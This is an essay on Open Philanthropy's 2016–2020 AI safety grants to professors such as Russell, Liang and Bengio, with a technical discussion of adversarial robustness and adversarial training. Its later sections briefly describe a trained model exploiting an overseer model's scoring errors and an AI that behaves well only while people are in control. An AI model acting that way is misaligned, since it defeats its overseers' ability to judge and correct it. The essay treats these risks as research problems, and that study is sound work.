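Open Philanthropy had looked for precedents. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists studies that the foundation commissioned on subjects such as American student movements and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed world affairs. The most relevant study was *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the foundation. He chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as the foundation saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good sources were available.

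His main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often worked. For an academic field, the methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. At the December 2017 event, Karnofsky said the foundation was trying to apply these lessons. He cited its grants to senior researchers, who would devote more of their laboratories to safety, and its new fellowship for junior researchers.

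The history fits that plan but gives little reason to prefer it to others. The finding that "the obvious methods often work" would have supported almost any mixture of grants to universities. In May 2016, the foundation had also announced that it wanted to involve leading researchers, almost a year before *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) presented the findings. Staff may have discussed the findings earlier, but the study looks more like a check on the plan than its origin.

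Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, is close to Dewey's picture of a profession that exists before people need it. Philanthropists and other funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. By the time government commissions and courts took up questions of medical ethics, bioethicists had done enough work to be accepted as the experts, and they had a lasting influence on the law. Muehlhauser thought the funders did most of the obvious things and were lucky that it made so much difference.

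The two failures Muehlhauser examined were cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Both bear on Karnofsky's fear of promoting safety research without the support of established scientists. Early advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and disparaged the scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. According to one cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warned might be biased, cryobiologists changed the rules of their societies to block cryonicists from joining.

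This is better evidence for Karnofsky's fear than any he offered in 2016. But Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the hostility had slowed either field. Both may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

Other evidence in the same study weighs against funding established professors. The people who built bioethics were often theologians and philosophers, who took over a subject doctors had neglected. Muehlhauser also drew on the political scientist Steven Teles, who studied how conservatives gained influence in American law. Teles concluded that existing organisations and leaders were unlikely to bring about much change, and that change had come from new organisations instead. By that reasoning, the foundation should have preferred new groups to university laboratories.

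One possible answer is that alignment research requires skills that were already concentrated in machine learning departments. Part of Teles's own history also supports using prestigious institutions. Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, spread after the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow.

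By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended economics seminars run by Henry Manne, a legal scholar. Teles thinks participants came because the seminars were intellectually stimulating, and that networks formed as a by-product. His account suggests that a safety workshop would similarly need problems that researchers found interesting in themselves.

All these cases are limited evidence. Muehlhauser investigated bioethics fairly thoroughly but the others much more quickly, and he described his conclusions about them as impressions. Choosing cases with good sources also favours fields that grew large enough for someone to write their history.

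### From laboratories to researchers: an illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how the plan could produce a field and how easily it could fail. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a funder supports 10 laboratories, each with 3 doctoral students working on safety. The students all start together and finish after five years, and each laboratory then takes on 3 new ones. Half of the graduates stay in safety research permanently, and one in five of those who stay immediately starts a funded laboratory with 3 safety students.

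With *L* laboratories, *s* students in each, a share *r* who stay and a share *p* of those who become professors, the number of researchers is:

- after five years: *L* × *s* × *r* = 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15
- after ten years: *L* × *s* × *r* × (2 + *p* × *s* × *r*) = 15 × (2 + 0.3) = 34.5

The 2 stands for the two groups of students from the original laboratories, who supply 30 researchers, and the 0.3 for the new laboratories, which add only 4.5. Most of the growth over ten years comes from paying for more students, and the self-sustaining cycle has barely begun.

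Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, rounded to whole people:

| Assumption | After five years | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 15 | 35 |
| 20 laboratories instead of 10 | 30 | 69 |
| 6 students per laboratory instead of 3 | 30 | 78 |
| All graduates stay instead of half | 30 | 78 |
| One in ten graduates stays | 3 | 6 |
| Two in five who stay become professors | 15 | 39 |

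The number of students per laboratory and the share who stay in the field have the same effect in the formula. In practice, the share who stay matters most, because a funder can choose how many students to pay for but not what they do afterwards, and because the share could plausibly be anywhere from very low to fairly high. If one in ten stayed instead of half, the field would be four-fifths smaller, and the funder would not learn which figure was right until the first students had graduated.

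Muehlhauser reports that Manne also ran a fellowship that helped economics students obtain law degrees, and that 16 of its 33 fellows, or 48%, found academic positions, mostly in law schools. This is close to the half assumed above, but some of those academics may have stopped working on law and economics. Counting academics would also miss AI safety graduates who stay in the field by joining a company's safety team.

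Even an accurate share would not show how much the funder had achieved, because some students would have gone into safety research without the money. If 12 of the 15 researchers in the starting case would have done so, the grants added 3. This problem was especially serious for the fellowship, which selected students who already wanted to work on the long-term impacts of AI. That interest probably made them more likely to stay in the field, but also more likely to have entered it without the fellowship. Students who joined a funded professor's laboratory for other reasons might leave safety research more often, but those who stayed would be more likely to have entered the field because of the grant.

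## Which researchers were funded, for how much and on what terms?

Open Philanthropy committed about $13.8 million to university professors through its ten main faculty grants of 2016–2020:

| Date | Recipients | Sum | Research topic | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell and seven colleagues, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | How AI systems can learn human values | Establish AI safety as a field and make it easier to enter |
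| March 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $25,000 | Planning | Give Liang time to take part in the foundation's investigation |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang and about three students, Stanford | $1,337,600 over four years | Robustness, verification, uncertainty, goals expressed in language | Train younger researchers, make technical progress, establish the field |
| July 2017 | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, McGill | $2,400,000 over four years | AI safety, with the choice of projects left open | More safety research, and more people who know both machine learning and the risks |
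| October 2017 | Sergey Levine, Anca Dragan and four students, Berkeley | $1,450,016 over four years | Robots with wrongly specified goals | Train younger researchers, make technical progress, help the field grow |
| 2018 | Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramer, Stanford | $100,000 | Machine learning security | Nudge the field towards work relevant to safety |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 over three years | Generative models for robustness and interpretability | Pay for doctoral students and summer undergraduates |
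| November 2019 | Russell's centre, Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | The centre's existing research | Pay for students and postdoctoral researchers |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 over three years | Robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences | Pay for students |
| December 2020 | Chris Maddison, Toronto | $520,000 over four years | Understanding, predicting and controlling machine learning systems | Pay for three students and a postdoctoral researcher |

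Berkeley received about $9.5 million of this, or 68%, although some of the money for Russell's centre may have gone to his collaborators at Cornell and Michigan. The Montreal grant made up 17% of the total, the three Stanford grants 11% and the Toronto grant 4%. Concentrating the money made it easier for funded students to meet one another, but it left students at most universities with no funded professor nearby, and the foundation also wanted safety to become a normal subject across machine learning.

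Russell's centre and Levine and Dragan's project, both concerned with giving AI systems the right goals, received 52% of the money. Four projects named robustness or security among their topics: Liang's, Boneh's, Steinhardt's, and Abbeel and Tamar's. Together they received about $3.7 million, or 27% of the total, though Liang and Steinhardt planned to work on other problems too. The other 21% went to Montreal and Toronto, for research that the foundation described too broadly to classify.

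Open Philanthropy published detailed terms only for Russell, Liang and the Montreal group, and usually gave a paragraph or two for the others. It wrote that Abbeel and Tamar's students would work on classifiers, reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which a system copies a demonstrator. They would also study uses of generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* describes the same project as work on interpretable decision-making and doesn't mention robustness in its statement of purpose, so one grant could evidently fit under more than one heading.

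Open Philanthropy explained the Stanford security gift more fully. It considered Tramer a very strong student and expected good security research to be very important for AI safety. It also thought more money for such subjects would move the field in a good direction, and called the gift a small nudge.

Two of the later recipients already had ties to the foundation. Steinhardt, whose grant appears in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, had been a technical advisor, and Maddison had been an AI fellow, according to Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research*. Their grants are therefore weak evidence that the foundation was winning over people who weren't already interested.

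Some grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $6,771 for a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It paid Steinhardt and three others $2,351 for technology costs in a study of robustness to attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen. It also gave $55,000 to Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard at Johns Hopkins to study the principles behind neural network training and performance, which is basic research rather than work on a recognisable safety problem. Just after this period, Open Philanthropy recommended its first large grant for adversarial robustness alone, $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

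### Stuart Russell's centre

Open Philanthropy announced its largest faculty grant, which supported Russell's work, on 29 August 2016. Russell had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It therefore did not need to persuade him to take up the subject.

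The centre's proposed topics were close to alignment in the strict sense. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers a goal that would explain it. Another was how to define a goal using concepts such as "health" and "death", which are only partly defined and which a machine cannot observe directly. The researchers might also study human inconsistency, trade-offs between people, and whether values stay stable over long periods.

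Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other funders, but he had allocated most of it or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied for a National Science Foundation grant of roughly $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result, because such grants were very competitive and it knew of no other likely funder in the near future. So it is fairly plausible that the centre would not have opened when it did without Open Philanthropy's grant.

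When staff made the grant, they forecast a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant technical advisor would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Because $2 million was well above the grant's yearly average, the centre also had to raise money from others to meet the first condition. It could meet both conditions without having solved any technical problem.

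Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a later supplement of $200,000 to this support. Open Philanthropy also gave $705,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation that hired machine learning researchers and worked with the centre. The $13.8 million total excludes that grant, so it somewhat understates what Russell's group received.

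### Percy Liang's grant

Liang's case shows most clearly how the foundation dealt with a professor whose research did not already centre on AI risk. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* explains that the initial $25,000 was meant to let him spend significant time on Open Philanthropy's investigation, which would determine whether his group received a much larger grant. A busy professor has little reason to spend weeks discussing unfamiliar problems with a funder who may then say no. The foundation could pay for those discussions before committing itself, for less than 2% of the eventual sum.

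Open Philanthropy asked Liang which problems he planned to work on, why he thought they were important and how he might make progress. According to *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he planned to start with some of these four topics: adversarial robustness, verification of the software that implements machine learning systems, calibrated uncertainty, and supervision in natural language.

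Supervision in natural language is a form of reward learning. A person specifies a system's goals through dialogue, in English or an engineered language, instead of writing a numerical reward. For example, a household robot told to tidy a desk might ask whether the loose papers are rubbish. The other topics concern reliability, so a single proposal covered both of the foundation's priorities for technical research, reward learning and reliability.

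Two technical advisors reviewed the proposal and recommended the grant. Both were largely positive, but they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts of the proposal. The foundation attributed these disagreements mainly to different intuitions about which directions were promising, and could easily imagine coming to agree with Liang. Dewey had doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful.

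The foundation therefore funded Liang without first trying to settle the disagreements, because it expected to learn more by keeping the agenda open and having him discuss it with the advisors, other grantees and other AI research organisations. It said it was highly confident that Liang understood and shared its interests and values.

The grant ran from July 2017 to July 2021 and paid roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work, alongside about three graduate students. Staff would talk with him in depth roughly every six months, and perhaps informally once a month. They wanted to know how the research was going, whether the team's view of the problems or its priorities had changed, and whether the foundation could help in other ways.

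Renewal would depend on the advisors' judgement of Liang's work, his plans, and how well his programme had brought students into the field. The foundation set no target for any of these. It was optimistic about renewing, and thought the most likely reason not to renew was that Liang might decide alignment research didn't suit him or his students.

The test for students was also vague. The foundation did not say whether a student who wrote a good thesis on adversarial examples and then took a job unrelated to safety would count as someone brought into the field.

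### Montreal and the warning about half the money

Bengio's group was one of the world's leading deep learning laboratories, and many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time there before moving to other universities or to companies. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) gives this as an important reason for the grant. A student who began working on safety in Montreal might later introduce the subject elsewhere.

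The institute was already fairly well funded. Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and the foundation gave him that amount for four years, a total of $1.6 million. Pineau and Precup estimated that they could use $200,000 a year between them, which accounted for the other $800,000 of the grant.

Russell needed money to open a centre, while Bengio could have continued his existing research without the grant. The Montreal grant could therefore achieve much more by changing what people worked on than by paying for safety projects the laboratory would have done anyway.

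Bengio proposed several research directions. The foundation's advisors thought some were quite likely to be valuable and had reservations about others. He could change direction if something better came up. The foundation particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with others in AI safety, but it expected to consider the grant worthwhile even if Bengio only carried out the projects he had described.

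Staff planned to visit Montreal for several days in the first few months, speak with Bengio after six months and then speak with him once a year. They planned to check in with Liang more often, even though his grant was smaller. The foundation planned to decide in 2020 whether to renew the Montreal grant, and expected to do so if the research was going well and both sides better understood how it was likely to be valuable.

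The foundation also warned Bengio that it would probably not renew his funding if he was using half or more of its money on directions it did not find particularly promising. Liang's terms did not include this warning. If the threshold applied to Bengio's own $1.6 million, he could have spent almost $800,000 on such directions without reaching it. That is a generous allowance, but a funder has to make one if it expects many projects to fail.

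The foundation never explained why only Bengio's terms included a threshold. It may have been less sure how far he agreed with it. It described a "significant overlap" between his views on AI safety and its own, which is weaker than what it wrote about Liang. Its advisors' doubts don't explain the difference, since they applied to parts of both proposals.

### Why leave the agenda open?

The foundation left the research agenda open mainly because nobody knew which safety research would turn out to matter. If its advisors disagreed, a fixed agenda would have meant choosing one intuition and holding a professor to it for four years, even though the professor would be learning about the problems and might find a better one. Levine and Dragan had the same freedom under the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. They planned to begin by studying how wrongly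 specified goals make robots misbehave in obvious or subtle ways, and could change their focus later.

Flexible terms also suited the aim of building a field. Students who help choose a problem learn to judge which problems are worth working on, which they may not learn by carrying out a funder's list of tasks.

The foundation gave up much of its control over the research. The published terms set no milestones or required results, though the grant agreements may have been stricter. The terms were looser still for the Stanford security money, which Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Machine Learning Security Research* describes as an unrestricted gift. Staff could ask questions, offer advice and introduce grantees to one another, but their strongest sanction was to refuse a second grant once the first ended.

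The threat of not renewing a grant is weakest against the researchers the foundation most wanted, because a famous professor with plenty of other funding can afford to lose one grant. A junior professor may depend on renewal, but has less influence over the field. If Bengio had gradually returned to his earlier interests, the foundation would have had to persuade him to change course, and he would have lost little by refusing.

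An open agenda also makes relabelling harder to detect. If a professor moves from alignment to ordinary work on image classifiers, they may have changed their mind about what matters, or they may be returning to what the laboratory would have done anyway, and the resulting papers might look the same. The foundation relied on regular conversations to tell the difference. These were probably better than any written condition, since a professor who can relabel a proposal can also relabel a progress report, but they worked only if staff and advisors could recognise a poor reason for the change.

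### What did a student-year cost?

Dividing each grant by the number of students and years gives a rough price for one student working for one year:

| | Stanford: Liang | Berkeley: Levine and Dragan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | $1,337,600 | $1,450,016 |
| Student-years | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Cost per student-year | about $111,500 | about $90,600 |
| Professors' time | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 years | 2 × 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 years |

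The calculation assigns the whole grant to the students, including anything spent on the professors' time, equipment or university charges, so these figures are not student salaries. It also assumes every student stayed for all four years. If one of Liang's three students had started a year late, the Stanford figure would rise to $121,600. The difference between the two universities is therefore too small to show that either was better value.

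The last row shows that the money mostly paid for students' time, with 15 student-years for each year of a professor's time at Stanford and 10 at Berkeley. Students did most of the work, but the professors' attention may still have been more valuable, since students need someone to teach them.

A fellowship paid directly to a student cost less, at $50,000 a year plus tuition and fees, but it paid for none of a professor's time and gave the professor no reason to offer a safety topic.

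If all $13.8 million of the main faculty grants had gone to students, at roughly $100,000 per student per year, it would have paid for about 138 student-years, or 28 five-year doctorates. That is close to the 30 students in the previous section's illustrative calculation. The real number may have been lower, because Russell's centre and the other laboratories also spent money on things besides students.

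### Professors' share of the AI budget

*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 article, put the foundation's total giving on AI risk to that point at around $7.5 million. The grant to Russell's centre made up about 74% of that.

The proportions changed greatly in 2017. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, put the year's AI grants at about $40 million, of which $30 million went to the AI developer OpenAI. Another $6.5 million went to MIRI, Berkeley and Liang in three grants for technical safety research. MIRI received $3,750,000 of this, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, and the two university grants came to about $2.8 million.

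Karnofsky did not mention the Montreal grant in that breakdown, though it was larger than either of the university grants he named. With the Montreal grant and Liang's planning grant included, professors received about $5.2 million in 2017, which was 13% of the AI total and roughly half of the AI funding that did not go to OpenAI.

Good Ventures also lists an even larger grant from the AI programme for policy research, $55 million in January 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That grant and OpenAI's totalled $85 million, about six times the ten faculty grants combined. The faculty programme was important to the foundation's strategy for technical research but was a small part of its spending on AI.

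The OpenAI grant also gave Open Philanthropy much more influence. The foundation committed $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had approached the foundation about funding for safety research, and the foundation proposed this partnership in reply. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

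The foundation explained the size of its OpenAI grant partly by when transformative AI might arrive. It thought the cause would matter most if this happened within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also disliked providing too large a share of any group's budget, and OpenAI had other funding. The first reason also counts somewhat against university grants, because a professor's laboratory would probably not build transformative AI.

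But Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisors in judging OpenAI to be so important, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked there. Both also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. These connections make the advisors' judgement weak evidence that OpenAI deserved almost six times as much money as that year's professors combined, though they don't show that the advisors were wrong about OpenAI.

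## What do robustness problems have to do with catastrophic accidents?

A neural network that misreads a slightly altered picture of a panda harms nobody. But according to Open Philanthropy, Liang thought the general principles behind his proposed reliability research were reasonably likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks from AI, although that benefit would be much harder to evaluate. Whether he was right depends partly on why these errors happen.

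### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose such a model has 1,000 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The model answers "panda" when the score is above zero. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01.

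The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but they all push in the same direction:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

A picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5, so the model no longer answers "panda".

If the attacker had instead tossed a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it, most of the changes would have cancelled out. Their total would typically be about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03, far too little to change the answer. The total effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while that of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. With a million inputs, the chosen changes would have about 1,000 times the effect of random ones.

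This is why a model can pass a test with random disturbances and still be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a network that read handwritten digits. Their adversarial examples, which people could still read easily, fooled it 89.4% of the time. After training on randomly disturbed digits, the error rate was still 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

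Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks, though not linear, behaved linearly enough for the same explanation to apply. Attacks based on this idea work well, but the explanation is more doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that the networks it examined were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The linear case shows how small changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

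### Training for the worst nearby case

Ordinary training makes the average loss small on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a goal that includes the attacker:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of L(f(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is an input, such as a picture, and *y* is its correct answer.
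- δ is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues allowed any change that moved no pixel by more than a fixed small amount, ε.
- f(*x* + δ; θ) is the answer that a model with parameters θ gives for the changed input, and L is the loss for that answer.
- "max" selects the allowed change that makes the loss largest, which is the attacker's task.
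- E is the expected value, the average of this worst loss over all the inputs that the source of the data might produce.
- "min" selects the parameters that make this average as small as possible, which is the purpose of training.

In the linear example, the attacker can lower the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Robust training therefore favours a model that gives pandas scores well above 1.0, or one that puts less total weight on its inputs.

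Finding the worst change exactly is usually impractical for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by searching step by step for changes that increased the loss. They repeated the search from as many as 100,000 random starting points for a single picture and found similar losses each time, which suggested that similar methods would not find a much worse change. Under their strongest attacks, their best models labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

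If the worst loss for a picture is small, no change in *S* will make the model misclassify it. But this measure leaves out changes outside *S*, and the E in the formula still averages over pictures. A model could do well on this measure and fail badly on a few rare inputs.

### From a misread picture to a catastrophe

In his 2017 talk, Dewey described the reliability problem as training AI systems in only a very limited subset of the situations they will eventually face. If these systems are to make important decisions in a fast-changing world, people need to be very sure that they won't act dramatically differently in situations they weren't trained on.

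Ordinary testing can't provide that assurance. Suppose testers put a system through 10,000 situations and see no serious failure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.03% would still have about a 5% chance of passing every test, since 0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.05. So the testers can't confidently rule out a rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures in a million decisions.

Whether 300 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. When no single action can be catastrophic, good average performance is enough, but in high-stakes settings, developers must prevent the worst failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) later made the same distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

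The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that real use resembles the tests and that nothing selects for inputs the system handles badly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, one simple model confused 3s with 7s in 1.6% of ordinary cases and 99% of adversarial ones, in which the images had been altered to cause errors.

Robustness problems can lead to accidents even without an attacker, because the training process can play the attacker's role. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack. Many plans for alignment use one model as an overseer that scores the behaviour of another. The essay explains that training then rewards the second model for exploiting the overseer's errors.

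The linear example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the overseer is a linear model with 1,000 inputs that describe another system's behaviour. Irrelevant variation in that behaviour would typically change the overseer's score by 0.03. But the other system is trained to raise that score, so training could find the combination of changes that adds 1.0 without improving the behaviour. Reward learning therefore depends on robustness, which is a much closer connection to alignment than a misclassified image of a panda. The essay appeared years after the first grants, though, so it is better evidence that the problems are connected than of why the foundation funded them.

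Some of the experts Dewey consulted expected alignment problems to disappear in the normal course of making AI useful. Adversarial examples are evidence against a simple version of that view, because better average performance had not made systems robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes systems with better-than-human accuracy that an attacker could often reduce to random guessing, and it treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance.

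### Distribution shift, uncertainty and verification

Distribution shift is closer to an accident than an adversarial example is, because it needs no attacker. Suppose a driving system always fails in snow but makes no other mistakes. If snow appears in 0.1% of its tests, its measured accuracy is 99.9%. If the system then moves to a place where 20% of driving is in snow, its accuracy falls to 80%, although the system hasn't changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others, had included this kind of failure.

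A system with reliable confidence estimates could limit the damage by handing doubtful cases to a person. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home assistant that has to send a sensitive text message. If it isn't confident that it heard the recipient's name correctly, it can ask before sending. But models at the time were often confident when they were wrong. The digit-reading network that failed on 89.4% of adversarial examples had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so trusting only its confident answers would have offered little protection. Calibration is also an average, so a model whose confidence is accurate on familiar inputs may be far too confident on unfamiliar ones.

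Verification means proving that attacks can't succeed, instead of testing whether they do. If a picture scores 1.5 in the linear example, the attacker can reduce its score to 0.5 at worst, so researchers know without trying any attacks that no allowed change can alter the answer. Similar proofs are much harder for deep networks, but Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, all of whom Open Philanthropy supported, published a method for small networks in 2018.

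Researchers had good reason to want proofs, because an unsuccessful attack may only mean that the attacker didn't search well enough. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) noted that later attacks had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. But a proof covers only a precisely stated property, such as "no pixel change below 0.01 alters the label". "The system never does anything its operators would deeply regret" is too vague to prove.

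### How far does the analogy hold?

Dewey warned that the fragility in his panda example was "not a full picture" of misalignment. Robustness research usually assumes that the correct answer is known and the disturbance is small, but neither assumption is safe for a powerful AI system acting in the world.

These two assumptions are connected. A barely altered picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda, so researchers can reuse the original label and score thousands of altered pictures automatically. Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, explained that the 2014 work limited the changes for this reason. The restricted task was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

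Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the best defences had essentially trained for the chosen measure and did not seem to resist other kinds of change. They altered only the background around handwritten digits, leaving the digits readable. The digit model that Mądry and colleagues had trained, then the strongest available under the usual rules, misclassified every altered image.

They mainly disputed the claim that this research made real systems more secure. They looked for a product or service that an attacker could compromise only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Many papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would be easier. The car must be able to handle missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind.

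They also noted that many defences made models worse on ordinary inputs. An attacker could submit unaltered pictures until the model got one wrong, so a defence could make a system less secure against the simplest attack.

This critique matters less to a funder worried about accidents than to one worried about hackers. Open Philanthropy didn't need a realistic attacker to justify studying why networks fail, and Gilmer and colleagues accepted that such research could be valuable as basic science. The failure of robustness to carry over from one kind of change to another is a more serious problem for the foundation, which hoped that lessons from image classifiers would apply to transformative AI. That is a much larger leap than from one set of altered digits to another.

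Brown and colleagues, who included both Christiano and Goodfellow, proposed a contest with no limit on the size of an attacker's changes. Models would label pictures as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain, and had to answer at least 80% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker could submit any picture, and would win if every human judge agreed on what it showed and the model gave the other label. The main prize would go to the first model that nobody could beat for 90 days. Brown and colleagues argued that a guarantee against confident mistakes would help prevent accidents as well as attacks.

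The contest's designers chose birds and bicycles because the contest still depended on people knowing the right answer. Alignment includes questions whose answers people don't agree on, such as whether an AI system should carry out a complicated economic plan whose effects nobody can foresee. In the robust objective, someone has to supply the label *y* and the loss function L before training starts. If either is wrong, robust training only makes the model more consistently wrong. Robust training also wouldn't stop a system from competently tampering with its reward sensor, as in Karnofsky's example.

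### Christiano's case for adversarial training

Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, proposed a way to use adversarial training for alignment in May 2016, before the first large faculty grant. It does not require the disturbance to be small, and a judge takes the place of a list of correct answers:

1. An adversary, which is itself an AI system, creates a situation, and the system in training responds.
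2. A judge examines the record and decides whether the system made a catastrophic decision.
3. If it did, the record goes into the training data with a penalty, and the process starts again.
4. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the system may act in the real world.

Adversarial training searches for rare failures instead of testing random situations, then trains the system to avoid them. The hope is that if a good adversary can't provoke the system into causing a catastrophe, the system won't cause one in the real world either.

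But this moves much of the difficulty to the judge. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano thought the judge should be a team of people and AI that was more competent than the system being trained. The adversary also can't try every possible situation, because their number grows exponentially. Christiano acknowledged that the approach had serious problems and did not think it could work on its own, but he hoped to combine it with other techniques.

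In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler followed Christiano in splitting alignment into two main problems. The first is that people find it hard to tell whether an AI system's actions are good, which makes it hard to give the system a good training signal. The second is avoiding catastrophic failures. Adversarial training addresses the second problem but doesn't solve the first, and it can't work well unless the first is solved.

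Ziegler and his colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a harmless substitute for catastrophe. They trained a classifier to reject a language model's story continuations if anyone was injured in them. People then looked for injuries the classifier missed, sometimes using a software tool, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure, but it did not guarantee that none remained. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano connected the work to the danger of an AI system that behaves well only while people are in control. He also disclosed that he had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board.

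Christiano, who was close to Open Philanthropy, made a specific argument in 2016 connecting adversarial training to catastrophic accidents, before the foundation began funding professors on a large scale. His proposal doesn't show how much this argument influenced particular grants. Open Philanthropy's page on Liang's grant, for example, doesn't mention it.

### The state of robustness research

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged that even the toy problem, robustness to small changes, remained largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many tests of defences still lacked rigour. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference in 2026. One of its four authors, Florian Tramèr, was the Stanford student whose security research Open Philanthropy had supported in 2018.

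Rando and colleagues argued that the problem had become harder since researchers turned from image classifiers to large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Researchers can easily check whether a classifier has mislabelled a cat, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Attackers can write almost anything, so the small-change limit no longer makes sense. Skilled people still found failures that automated searches missed. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that model can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

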